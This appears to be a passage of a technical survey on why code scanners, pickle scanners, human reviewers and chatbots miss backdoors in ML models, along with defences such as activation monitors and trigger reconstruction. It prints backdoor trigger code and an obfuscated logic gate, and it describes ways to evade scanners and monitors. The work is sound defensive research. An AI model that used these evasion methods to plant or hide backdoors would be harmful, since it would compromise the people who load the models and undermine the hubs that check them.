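CodeQL converts the program into a database that records its functions, its variables and how data passes between them. The user then queries the database, typically to check whether data from an untrusted source can reach a dangerous operation. Suppose a website takes a file name from a visitor, passes it through three functions and then deletes the file with that name. Each step looks harmless on its own, but CodeQL can follow the file name from the visitor to the deletion.

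### The white-block detector on paper

The simple detector described earlier, which looks for nine white pixels, fits into three lines of PyTorch:

```python
d = (torch.exp(x) - 1) ** 10
d = -F.max_pool2d(-d, kernel_size=3, stride=1)
h = h + F.adaptive_avg_pool2d(d.amax(1, keepdim=True), h.shape[-2:])
```

As before, x is the picture and h is the network's normal result. The second line has minus signs because PyTorch's standard pooling function finds the largest value in each block, and the detector needs the smallest.

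Bandit would find four function calls: an exponential, two kinds of pooling and a maximum. None of them is on the list of calls it flags, because they only do arithmetic.

Semgrep would flag this code only if one of its patterns matched one of these lines. Its common rules for PyTorch code cover things like the use of pickle, which doesn't appear here.

CodeQL's standard queries start from sources such as web requests, so they would probably not track a picture that a program passes to a model. A reviewer could write a query that treats the picture, x, as untrusted. CodeQL could then follow x through the three lines to the network's answer, but it would find no dangerous operation. If the query treated the answer as the dangerous operation, it would flag every image-recognition network, since the answer is supposed to depend on the picture.

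The result would be the same for a less carefully disguised backdoor. Briglia and colleagues detect their trigger word with the formula

T = max σ(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|))

where z is the number of a token in the user's text, τ is the number of the trigger token, and σ is the sigmoid, a standard function that turns large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative ones into nearly 0. If a token matches the trigger, the sigmoid receives 50 and gives about 1. If not, the two numbers differ by at least 1, so it receives −50 or less and gives about 0. The max keeps the highest result in the text.

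The researchers chose this formula because a reviewer might notice an `if` statement that checks for a particular token. A code scanner would be no more likely to flag the `if` statement than the formula, because ordinary programs compare values all the time. The disguise is useful only against people and tools that analyze the code's purpose.

### The argument and its premises

The reason scanners miss architectural backdoors can be set out in three premises:

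1. A code scanner reports only code that matches one of its rules.
2. The rules describe dangers to the computer and its data, such as running text as code or passing a stranger's input to the command line.
3. An architectural backdoor is arithmetic on the model's own input and does none of these things.

It follows that a scanner will not report the backdoor.

By design, none of the three tools has a description of what the network should do, so none can detect the error when the network fails to recognize a stop sign with a yellow square on it.

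The second premise is true of most rules, but there are exceptions. Langford and colleagues hid one backdoor in a Swin Transformer, an image-recognition network, by using Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like the Latin "x". The code appeared to use one variable but used three. PyCharm, a popular Python editor, displayed a warning about the unusual characters, though not about what the code did.

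The third premise depends on the attacker using only arithmetic. A scanner could well flag a backdoor that downloaded its trigger from a website or ran part of its code through `exec`, but the attacker doesn't need to do either.

Even a backdoor that steals data can meet the third premise. The batch-stealing backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* takes another customer's answer only by copying numbers from one row of an array to another. The code opens no file and makes no network connection, because the company's own server delivers the stolen answer.

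This argument is based on how the tools work and has had little direct testing. Langford and colleagues designed their backdoors for a user who checks models with Trail of Bits' tools, including its Semgrep rules, but they don't report running those tools on the backdoors. Siddiq and colleagues ran all three scanners on real model code but planted no backdoors in it. A fairly easy direct test would be to scan the published backdoors and the clean versions of the same networks, then compare the alerts.

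### Why it doesn't help that the technique is public

Researchers have openly described architectural backdoors since 2022 and have published working code. For many other threats, publication soon leads to a way of detecting them.

The first route is a vulnerability database, which lists products and the versions of them that have a flaw. A tool can check whether a computer has one of those versions installed. An architectural backdoor uses PyTorch functions, such as the exponential and pooling, that work as intended, so there is no faulty version to list. A database could list one malicious repository, but that entry would not cover the next one.

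A scanner can also look for an antivirus signature, which is a piece of text or a series of bytes that appears in every copy of the malware. This works when attackers reuse the same file, but an architectural backdoor has no fixed text to match because an attacker can write the same calculation in a huge number of ways.

The NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1, is a good example. Langford and colleagues' search program found this version:

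cos(tan(min(a, sinh(b))))

If either input is 0, the smaller value is 0, its tangent is 0, and the cosine of that is 1. If both inputs are 1, sinh(b) is about 1.18, so the smaller value is 1. Its tangent is about 1.557, and the cosine of that is about 0.013, which is close enough to 0 for a backdoor. The line therefore works as a logic gate, but few people reading it would recognise it as one.

The search found a set of such formulas in less than a minute, and the number of possible versions grows exponentially with the number of operations. Langford and colleagues also released the program, so an attacker can generate a gate that nobody has used before. They concluded that blocking every version is not feasible.

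### What the scanners report on real model code

Siddiq and colleagues ran the three scanners on the roughly 46,000 repositories with custom code that they found on five hubs. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many were leftovers or tools that never run when a model loads. They therefore traced which functions the loading files call and kept the 67,009 files that could run. The table shows the share of repositories in which each scanner raised at least one alert.

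| Hub | Repositories | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% |

Each scanner raised no alert for most repositories on the three large hubs. If the argument above is right, the scanners would usually raise no alert for a backdoored model definition either.

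The alerts were mostly about minor matters. Bandit raised about 95,000 on Hugging Face, 78% of them for `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers often use it in model code to check that an array has the expected shape. Bandit rates these alerts as low severity. Siddiq and colleagues count them as poor error handling, by far the largest class of weakness Bandit found on the hub.

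Some of Bandit's other alerts were more useful. It flagged 3,803 places where code downloads files from Hugging Face unsafely, for example without pinning a revision. Its most common high-severity alert, about a setting that protects web pages, appeared only 56 times.

Semgrep's alerts were more relevant to the dangers of loading a model. Of the Hugging Face alerts that it assigned to a class of weakness, 65% were for loading saved data unsafely, mostly with pickle, and 19% were for running text as code with `eval`. But its most frequently matched rule flagged the use of NumPy, a library for numerical work, inside PyTorch models, which poses little threat to the computer.

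CodeQL's results on Hugging Face are the strangest. Over 98% of its alerts, 34,132 in all, were for "Timing attack against secret", a weakness in code that checks passwords or other secrets, which model definitions rarely do. The check takes longer the more characters are right, so an attacker can work out the secret by measuring the time.

A likely explanation is that the word "token" has two meanings. In web software it is often a secret that proves a user has logged in, but in a language model it is a piece of text. A rule that uses variable names to identify secrets would not distinguish between them. This could also explain many of the 10,097 alerts that Bandit raised on Hugging Face for passwords written into the code, because language-model code often gives names to special tokens.

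Siddiq and colleagues instead take the timing alerts as a sign of poor security habits. They did not measure how many alerts in their sample were false. They cite an earlier result that 90.79% of Bandit's alerts were correct, but that figure may not apply to code where "token" has a different meaning.

The researchers also searched the repositories with YARA, a tool that looks for the text and byte patterns of known malware, using 7,657 public rules. It found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and the next most common were for signs of virtual machines (simulated computers). They saw no clear evidence of malware in these results.

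The study can't show how common architectural backdoors are, because none of the four tools checked for them. The Hugging Face repositories that Bandit flagged averaged about 34 alerts each, so even if someone added a rule for these backdoors, a user would have to find that alert among dozens about `assert`.

### Could someone write a rule for backdoors?

The easiest rule would match exact copies of published backdoors. Semgrep could do this well, because its patterns still match if the attacker only renames the variables. Such a rule would take almost no compute to run and would catch an attacker who copied the code from a research paper. But an attacker who knew about the rule could get past it in minutes by writing the calculation differently.

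A broader rule would soon cause false alarms. For example, a pattern matching every use of e^x − 1 would catch the first line of the white-block detector, but it would also flag hand-coded versions of ELU, a common function in harmless networks that uses the same expression for negative numbers.

A structural rule would ignore how the code is written and look at how the parts of the network are connected. The ban on direct paths from the input to a late layer, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested, is a rule of this kind. It would catch the white-block detector however the attacker wrote it. But it would also flag some honest designs:

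- Many networks that sharpen or clean up photographs calculate a correction and add it to the original picture, so the picture has a direct path to the output.
- Language models often process texts of different lengths together and fill the shorter ones with a padding token. The code compares each token with the padding token's number, and later layers use the result to ignore the padding.
- Models that work with both pictures and text often use a placeholder token to mark where the picture belongs. The code compares each token with the placeholder's number and inserts the picture's data where they match.

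The last design closely resembles the backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built. Both compare the user's tokens with a stored number and change what the later layers receive if one matches. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to work out what the stored number stands for and what the model does when it appears in the input.

Langford and colleagues propose a different structural rule, which bans long chains of operations without learned weights. They acknowledge that the rule would also flag Mish, a function in some legitimate networks that combines several such operations, and suggest listing known cases like this as exceptions. They also say that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular program for finding objects in pictures, looks a lot like a backdoor.

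A rule against direct paths from the input would also miss some backdoors. Langford and colleagues hid one in GoogLeNet, another image network. It reads only the network's final scores, which are computed after the picture has passed through every learned layer, so the rule would not flag it.

Structural checks work better when they test for an exact property. The researchers who built the batch-stealing backdoor also wrote a program to detect such attacks in ONNX graphs. It gives each customer's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation. If the network adds two numbers, for example, the sum carries the labels of both. The model passes if each customer's answer carries only that customer's label.

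The program saves memory by storing only the lowest and highest label for each value. These are enough to determine whether the value depends on one customer, in which case the two labels are the same, or on at least two.

The researchers ran the program on 1,680 model files from 519 Hugging Face repositories. It proved that 361 had no leaks between customers for the input sizes tested, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The program can analyse a file only if all the file's array sizes are fixed and the program has a rule for every operation in the graph.

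None of the 269 appeared to be an attack. They all used a legitimate operation that stores numbers in fewer bits and chooses the scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. One customer's data can therefore slightly affect another's answer, a leak that the researchers think would be hard to exploit.

This method can't be extended to backdoors in general. It treats any connection between one customer's input and another customer's answer as suspicious, because there should never be one. A backdoor's trigger is part of the customer's own input, which the answer is supposed to depend on. To flag a trigger, a rule would have to separate the right kind of dependence from the wrong kind, and nobody has an exact definition of the difference.

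### Review by people

Two small studies suggest that people usually don't find what a scanning rule misses, even though they can understand what a program is for.

Briglia and colleagues recruited 14 people who work on machine learning: ten doctoral students, a master's student and three people from industry. Each person received a clean and a backdoored definition of each of two models that handle pictures and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor made up about 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file. Participants had 15 minutes to read the files and choose the version of each model they preferred, and nobody told them about backdoors.

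Eight of the 14 people preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. They gave reasons such as coding style and what looked like extra features, and nobody raised a security concern.

The researchers then told the participants there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL. Nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people pointed to harmless code instead.

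The task was easier than a real review because the participants didn't have to find the right file among hundreds. But it was also harder, because they had only five minutes for four files and were not recruited as security specialists. A company worried about a model could give an expert several days.

The participants also had the clean and backdoored versions side by side. Free tools can list every line that differs between two files, and one would have isolated the backdoor if the rest of the code matched. The paper doesn't mention anyone using one. Outside the study, a user can make this comparison when a repository supplies its own code for a design already in the Transformers library, but not when the design is new, because no trusted copy exists.

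Langford and colleagues' earlier study covered more designs but had 11 participants, all from one university. In the first part, participants saw pairs of networks and had a minute to read each. In six of the pairs, one network had a backdoor, and participants preferred it in 12 of 36 choices. They mostly chose networks that were simple or familiar. Because the networks in each pair also differed in design, the result doesn't show whether the backdoors put anyone off.

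In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor was and gave participants two minutes to look for one in each file. According to the paper's detailed results, participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored files, or 37%. The paper's text gives the result as 10 of 55 cases, but 37% is the fairer figure because the 55 cases include 25 reviews of clean files. In about half of the successful reviews, participants had little confidence in their answer.

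The success rate varied by file. Four of the five people who reviewed EfficientNetV2 found its backdoor, compared with one of eight for GoogLeNet. Only one of six found the backdoor with the lookalike letters, even though PyCharm displayed its warning.

Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean files. The most common suspect was standard code that downloads trained weights from an outside link. This code contained no backdoor, but the suspicion was reasonable because weights from such a link could contain one. The second most common was code that adjusts image brightness using fixed numbers.

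Unexplained numbers in model code are a poor warning sign because legitimate networks contain many of them. MobileNetV3, a widely used image network for phones, has a 15-row table of settings that its designers found partly by automatic search. A reader can't tell from the code why one row has 2.5 and the next has 2.3.

Both teams warn that their samples are too small for statistical conclusions, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a quick read by a colleague. To make a longer review more manageable, Langford and colleagues suggest concentrating on the few places where the code uses data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance. A backdoor has to read such data, so the reviewer can skip most of the layers in between.

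### Review by language models

A language model can also read code and explain what it does without needing a rule for each version of a backdoor. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored definitions from their study to two free chatbots, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard. In the first of three prompts, they asked whether anything in the code was suspicious. In the second they asked about backdoors specifically, and in the third they explained architectural backdoors and included an example.

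ChatGPT did badly. With the first prompt it noticed only the lookalike letters, which it suggested were a typing error, and with the third it found nothing. Bard identified the backdoor in half of the files with each of the first two prompts, and some of its other answers would have helped an expert find it. The longer explanation did not improve Bard's results. With the third prompt it twice refused to answer and identified only two backdoors.

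Bard did better on the first two prompts than the participants, who scored 37%, but ChatGPT did not, so the paper's summary is only partly right that language models did better than people. Six files are also too few to establish a reliable difference.

ChatGPT and Bard both raised many false alarms when the prompt was vague. When asked whether anything in two clean networks was suspicious, ChatGPT flagged 15 harmless components and Bard flagged nine. When the researchers asked them to look for a backdoor instead, neither reported one in the clean files.

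These models are long out of date, so the test is weak evidence of what a current one would find. A newer model may be much better at recognizing that three lines of arithmetic respond to white pixels. It would still have to judge whether an honest designer could have wanted this, and a structural rule has the same difficulty with the placeholder token.

An attacker could test the backdoor against the language model a hub uses before uploading it, as they could with any detector. The hub could make this harder by keeping its prompts secret or changing models often. Before relying on the model's reviews, the hub would also need to test it on many more than two clean definitions to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

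## Scanners that look for malware inside model files

A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, not source code that a general code scanner could read. Model-file scanners such as PickleScan and ModelScan search that list for calls to functions that loading a model should not require.

### Reading a pickle without running it

The following instructions make up a complete pickle file that prints a greeting:

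```
GLOBAL   builtins print
MARK
UNICODE  hello
TUPLE
REDUCE
STOP
```

When Python loads the file, it runs the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack. `GLOBAL` imports the function `print` and puts it on the stack. The next three instructions add the word "hello" as the function's argument. `REDUCE` takes the function and its argument off the stack and calls the function, so "hello" appears on the screen. `STOP` ends the file.

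A scanner reads the same instructions without running them. Hugging Face does this with `pickletools.genops`, a standard Python function that lists each instruction and its argument. The scanner detects that the file imports `print` and that `REDUCE` would call it. Newer pickle files store the module and function names as separate pieces of text, which the `STACK_GLOBAL` instruction joins, so the scanner also has to keep track of earlier text.

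The scanner then compares the names with a list. A scanner with a blocklist flags any file that imports a function known to be dangerous. It would probably pass the greeting file, but would flag it if `print` were replaced with `posix.system`, which runs a command. A scanner with an allowlist accepts only files whose imported functions are all known to be harmless. It would probably reject the greeting file, because a model doesn't need to print anything to load.

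### Blocklists and allowlists

PickleScan and ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, both use blocklists. Trail of Bits points out that a complete blocklist would have to cover the dangerous functions in nearly every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

A blocklist can also flag a function that is usually harmless. Python's `getattr` looks up a named part of an object, which an attacker could use to reach a dangerous function. Hugging Face labels `getattr` unsafe. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, found 3,775 uses of it in pickle models on Hugging Face. They checked what the files passed to the function and found no malicious use.

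Allowlists, by contrast, can block harmless files. PyTorch's restricted loader, now its default, uses an allowlist to limit what a pickle file can do while it loads. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickle files, and found that the loader would refuse at least one file in 219 of them (15.4%). Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the functions the loader would refuse came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

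Such refusals can lead developers to turn the protection off. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled the restricted loader so that the library's own models would load. Flair's users therefore have to rely on scanners, but Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports in a popular flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the file was harmless.

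PickleBall analyses each library's source code to make a separate allowlist for it. It starts with the library's definition of a model, finds the type of each part, then the types of those parts, and continues until it finds nothing new. It then lists what a benign file may import and, in a much shorter list, what the file may call. For the speech library PyAnnote, it allowed 1,085 imports and 64 calls. If a file imports something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

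Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) later ran several other tools on the same files, including their own ModelShield, which loads a model and records what it does.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Honest files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
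| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Blocklist and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One general allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour when run | 47 | 0 |

All three blocklist tools let some malware through, while the two allowlist tools stopped all of it. The allowlist tools refused many more harmless models than ModelScan or PickleScan flagged, but ModelAudit's 91 false alarms outnumbered PickleBall's 51 refusals. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed called functions that weren't on its blocklist. According to Ali and Case, ModelScan's 16 false alarms came from `getattr`. PickleBall's refusals may be easier to fix because 44 of the 51 involved two versions of YOLO, a program for finding objects in pictures, whose files refer to the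 same code by inconsistent names.

The test probably overstates how well the blocklist scanners work. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from two earlier scanning studies, so malware that no scanner had yet caught was largely missing. Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall also needed some manual preparation, including changes to the source code of five libraries.

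In Ali and Case's test, Fickling, the Trail of Bits scanner that uses an allowlist, caught only two of the malicious files and flagged all 252 clean ones. Trail of Bits had reported that Fickling passed 99% of clean files. Ali and Case attribute their result to crashes and to PyTorch files that Fickling could not read, so these numbers are weak evidence about the allowlist itself.

*SafePickle* (2026) argues that a restricted loader, unlike a scanner, has to start loading a file that may be harmful, and the file may then get past the loader's restrictions. The paper proposes a scanner that learns to recognise malicious pickles from more detailed features than the names of their imports.

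### Watching a model run

ModelShield checks a file by observing its effects on the computer. To open a file, connect to a network or start another program, a program must send the operating system a request, called a system call. ModelShield loads the model in a separate process and records the system calls made by that process and any programs it starts. It also tracks which calls the model triggered, because PyTorch alone can make thousands while loading a file.

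The tool then compares the calls with 195 attack patterns. In one pattern, the model opens a private login key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Reading the key alone does not raise an alarm. For most formats, ModelShield also gives the model a made-up input, because some malware runs only when somebody uses the model.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 benign models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of those 37, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of these only printed text. Nine others needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, four failed before doing anything harmful, and one contained no malicious code. After Ali and Case installed the missing software, ModelShield detected five more.

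Whether the 23 files count as misses depends on what "malicious" means. A person deciding whether to load a file may not care about code that prints a joke, but a hub has a good reason to flag it because the publisher could replace it with worse code in the next commit.

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and 0.07 for PickleScan. Ali and Case estimate that one copy of ModelShield could check about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, 23 copies would need about a month to check as many models as there were repositories in Düzgün's count of Hugging Face. The tests limited each file to 5 GB, which would exclude many large language models. ModelShield runs only on Linux, and it can miss malware that activates only on a particular date or in response to a particular input.

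### How much malware the scanners find

Zhao and colleagues carried out one of the first large searches, running their tool, MalHug, for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. MalHug extracted suspicious code from model files, followed how data moved through it and searched for known malicious patterns. It found 91 malicious models in 705,991 repositories, 76 in pickle or a related format and 15 in Keras. The researchers then reviewed the code by hand and found that some of it was harmless demonstrations by other researchers.

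Commercial figures are much higher. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company's Guardian scanner had checked more than four million model versions and found about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or roughly seven each. These issues aren't confirmed attacks, because Guardian treats any code that a model can run as unsafe, whatever its purpose. The company says it does this because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. It also sells the scanner, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

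Ali and Case used ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a site for data scientists. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 12 of these (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%).

This comparison favours ModelShield because it originally found all 41. Ali and Case therefore ran the other four scanners on 10,000 models and checked every alert by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield's alerts were far more reliable than theirs, but it had missed three of the eight.

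One of the 41 models was disguised as a version of Qwen2 that should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. Loading the model gave an outsider control of the user's computer. It had been downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164 models.

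These studies can't show whether malware is becoming more common. MalHug searched models that had built up over several years, while ModelShield checked recent uploads, and the two tools use different definitions of malware.

### Different verdicts on the same file

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, and recorded each scanner's verdict. Some contained a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold the publisher's own Python code. Others used the Skops file format. PickleScan classified all the files below as "not a pickle".

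| Test file | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras model without a Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Skops model | No issue | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

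ClamAV found nothing because it doesn't look for threats specific to models. Protect AI's scanner flagged the harmless Lambda layer because it warns about such layers without determining what their code does. It also missed the malicious layer in the newer Keras format, so even its detection of Lambda layers was unreliable.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a more selective scanner, which finds code that runs when a model loads and then checks whether that code is malicious. In Digregorio and colleagues' test, JFrog still gave the harmless Lambda layer a more severe label than Protect AI did, although the second check should clear harmless code. JFrog and Hugging Face each flag some models that the other does not, according to JFrog's documentation.

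Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. A single scanner can therefore catch malware that the others miss, but a single false alarm also gets a harmless file labelled "Unsafe". The Skops result is more worrying, because the hub labelled the malicious files "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported the format. A label such as "Not checked" would have been accurate.

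### Files that get past the scanners

Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past these scanners, and attackers have too. Hugging Face's scan missed the two web-shell models that ReversingLabs found. ReversingLabs told CyberScoop that scanners process pickle files differently from the software that loads them. A scanner may therefore fail to analyse a file that Python can still run.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), published on 2 December, disclosed three serious flaws in PickleScan that could let malicious models through. The Hacker News reports that JFrog had privately told PickleScan's developers about the flaws on 29 June and that the developers released a corrected version, 0.0.31, on 9 September. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every earlier version as affected by one of the flaws. Anyone who runs PickleScan on their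 own computer therefore has to keep it up to date.

Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of getting past scanners. ModelShield detected all of them, because the malware still had to take a harmful action once it ran. By their count, ModelScan detected nine, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. Protect AI pays outside researchers to report such gaps and received more than 200 reports about model files in the first six months.

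### What safetensors changes

The safetensors format keeps this kind of malware out of the weights file, so a pickle scanner has nothing to look for there. All 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan used pickle or formats that can contain pickle data, which is good evidence that safetensors blocks the method attackers have used most.

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, but pickle was still common in the latest detailed count. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. About 21% had no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Zhao and colleagues had found that more than 55% of models across the hub used pickle in July 2024. The two figures don't establish a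 decline, because the earlier one covers the whole hub and the later one only popular repositories.

Kellas and colleagues counted more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads from repositories containing pickle models. This overstates how often people load pickle files, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also had safetensors files, which Transformers uses when both are available. Even after a developer stops using pickle, people who fine-tune its models can add pickle files. For example, Meta released Llama 4 as safetensors, but some fine-tuned versions include an extra pickle file containing the training settings.

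The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) credits the format with preventing arbitrary code execution. That protection covers only the weights file. A publisher can still add harmful loading code to the repository, such as the cryptocurrency miner that ran when users turned on `trust_remote_code`, or a harmful chat template, as Mir2k did. ModelShield would probably not have flagged Mir2k's templates, because loading the model did nothing to the computer.

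### Why a backdoored model would still pass

Even a scanner that found all malware and never raised a false alarm would pass the backdoored traffic-sign network. When saved as a pickle file, that network needs only the ordinary functions for rebuilding arrays of numbers, which belong on any allowlist.

ModelShield would not detect the backdoor by running the network either. Its made-up picture would almost certainly not contain the yellow square. Even if it did, the network would only mislabel a stop sign, which involves no harmful system call. The white-block detector would pass for the same reason.

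Kellas and colleagues say that PickleBall does not protect against backdoors in the weights, and they recommend a separate defence. Guardian has some rules for architectural backdoors in stored graphs, but to apply them it must examine the network's calculations as well as the functions that the file calls.

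## Searching for the backdoor itself in graphs and weights

How to search for a backdoor depends on where the attacker put it. A tool can look for an architectural backdoor by reading the model's graph. A model can have millions of learned weights, and each means little on its own, so a tool looking for a weight backdoor has to compare them with the weights of other models, or run the network and study how it responds.

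### What a graph inspector looks for

A tool can follow the connections in a stored graph from the input to the answer and look for features found in published backdoors:

- **A path from the input that bypasses the learned weights.** The white-block detector needs one to receive the original picture.
- **A comparison with a stored constant.** The backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built compares each token's number with the trigger's.
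- **A gated addition.** The detector's result switches an addition to the network's normal calculation on or off.

Each of these features also occurs in harmless networks. Many language models contain gates, for example, but those are usually controlled by learned weights rather than by fixed arithmetic, as in these backdoors. A tool that flagged only branches with all three features would raise fewer false alarms than one that flagged each feature separately. It would also miss more backdoors, such as the GoogLeNet one that reads only the network's final scores.

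The tool has to examine every number stored in the model, including those that aren't trainable weights. Briglia and colleagues saved their steering vector as a buffer, PyTorch's term for such numbers, so a user who listed only the trainable weights would not see it.

Childress and colleagues consider a backdoor made by changing a single layer the easiest to find and remove. A separate branch is harder to remove if it shares parts of the normal network. The hardest case is a trigger detector split across several layers, because no single part looks malicious. Finding a backdoor that a malicious compiler added would require reverse engineering the compiled program.

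### Protect AI's checks and the SoccerTwos model

Guardian, the Protect AI scanner that Hugging Face uses, already checked ONNX files for architectural backdoors, and by April 2025 Protect AI had added a check for TensorFlow's saved models. The company's progress report gives no error rate for either check and no count of the architectural backdoors they found. Its paragraph headed "Identified additional architectural backdoors" states only that the checks now cover more formats.

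Guardian's 352,000 alerts cover every kind of issue it reports, but a sentence in the introduction to Childress and colleagues' survey seems to attribute them all to structures that resemble architectural backdoors.

The survey names one flagged model, a public file called SoccerTwos.onnx. SoccerTwos is a practice exercise in which simulated players learn to play football in teams of two. Guardian labelled the file "Suspicious" and reported that it had an architectural backdoor. However, Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis showing that a trigger can activate the suspicious part, so they don't count the model as a confirmed attack.

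It is therefore still unclear whether the file was malicious or a false alarm. A false alarm seems more likely, because game-playing networks often contain fixed logic that blocks illegal moves and can look like a gate. An attacker would also gain little from a football exercise. Someone could check by tracing the flagged branch, working out which input would activate it and testing that input on the model.

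### Monitoring a model while it runs

Briglia and colleagues tested a defence that monitors a model's internal numbers while the model processes an input. It doesn't read the code or the graph, although they describe it in their abstract as an inspection of the model's executable logic.

Neighbouring layers usually produce similar lists of numbers, but a steering vector added at one layer causes a sudden change. The monitor measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. If h₀, h₁ and so on are the lists from successive layers, the monitor records

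cos(h₀, h₁), cos(h₁, h₂), …

for the whole network. The researchers gave the results for clean inputs to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, and set a threshold beyond which an input counts as suspicious.

| Model and task | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, picture search | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, refusing to answer | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

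These false alarm rates are per input, not per model. A service receiving 10,000 clean requests a day would have about 260 false alarms with the Qwen3-VL monitor and 993 with the BLIP monitor.

An alarm can at least help identify the trigger. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers traced the unusual numbers back to the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases, and removing the word stopped the alarm in 491. For BLIP, they found the word containing the trigger in 94.0% of cases.

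The defender needs access to the model's internal numbers and a set of clean inputs for the same task. The method also relies on the attacker adding the whole steering vector at one layer. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread smaller changes over several layers to avoid detection.

Monitors can also work for backdoors in the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers used the activations of backdoored language models to detect when the models were about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%, and some worked without any information about the trigger. But a monitor has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so it is more useful to a company running a model than to a hub checking an upload.

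### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A tool can try to find a backdoor before anyone uses it by working out the trigger. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for networks that sort pictures into classes. It relies on the idea that a small sticker can make a backdoored network put any picture in the attacker's chosen class, whereas forcing a different class normally takes a much larger change.

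The method changes a picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

where p is a pattern and m is a mask that determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel remains, and where m is 1, the pattern covers it completely. The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the network's classes and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a set of clean pictures and measure how far the network is from putting all of them in the chosen class.
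3. Adjust the mask and pattern to bring the answers closer to that class while keeping the mask small. The tool uses the same mathematics as training, but changes the pattern and leaves the weights alone.
4. Repeat until the mask can't get much smaller without losing its effect.
5. Do the same for every other class and compare the sizes of the masks.

Suppose a network has ten classes and the smallest masks cover 9, 62, 66, 70, 72, 76, 78, 80, 84 and 90 pixels. The median is 74. The distances from the median have a median of 7, which Neural Cleanse multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The nine-pixel mask is 65 pixels below the median, so its anomaly score is

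65 / (1.4826 × 7) ≈ 6.3

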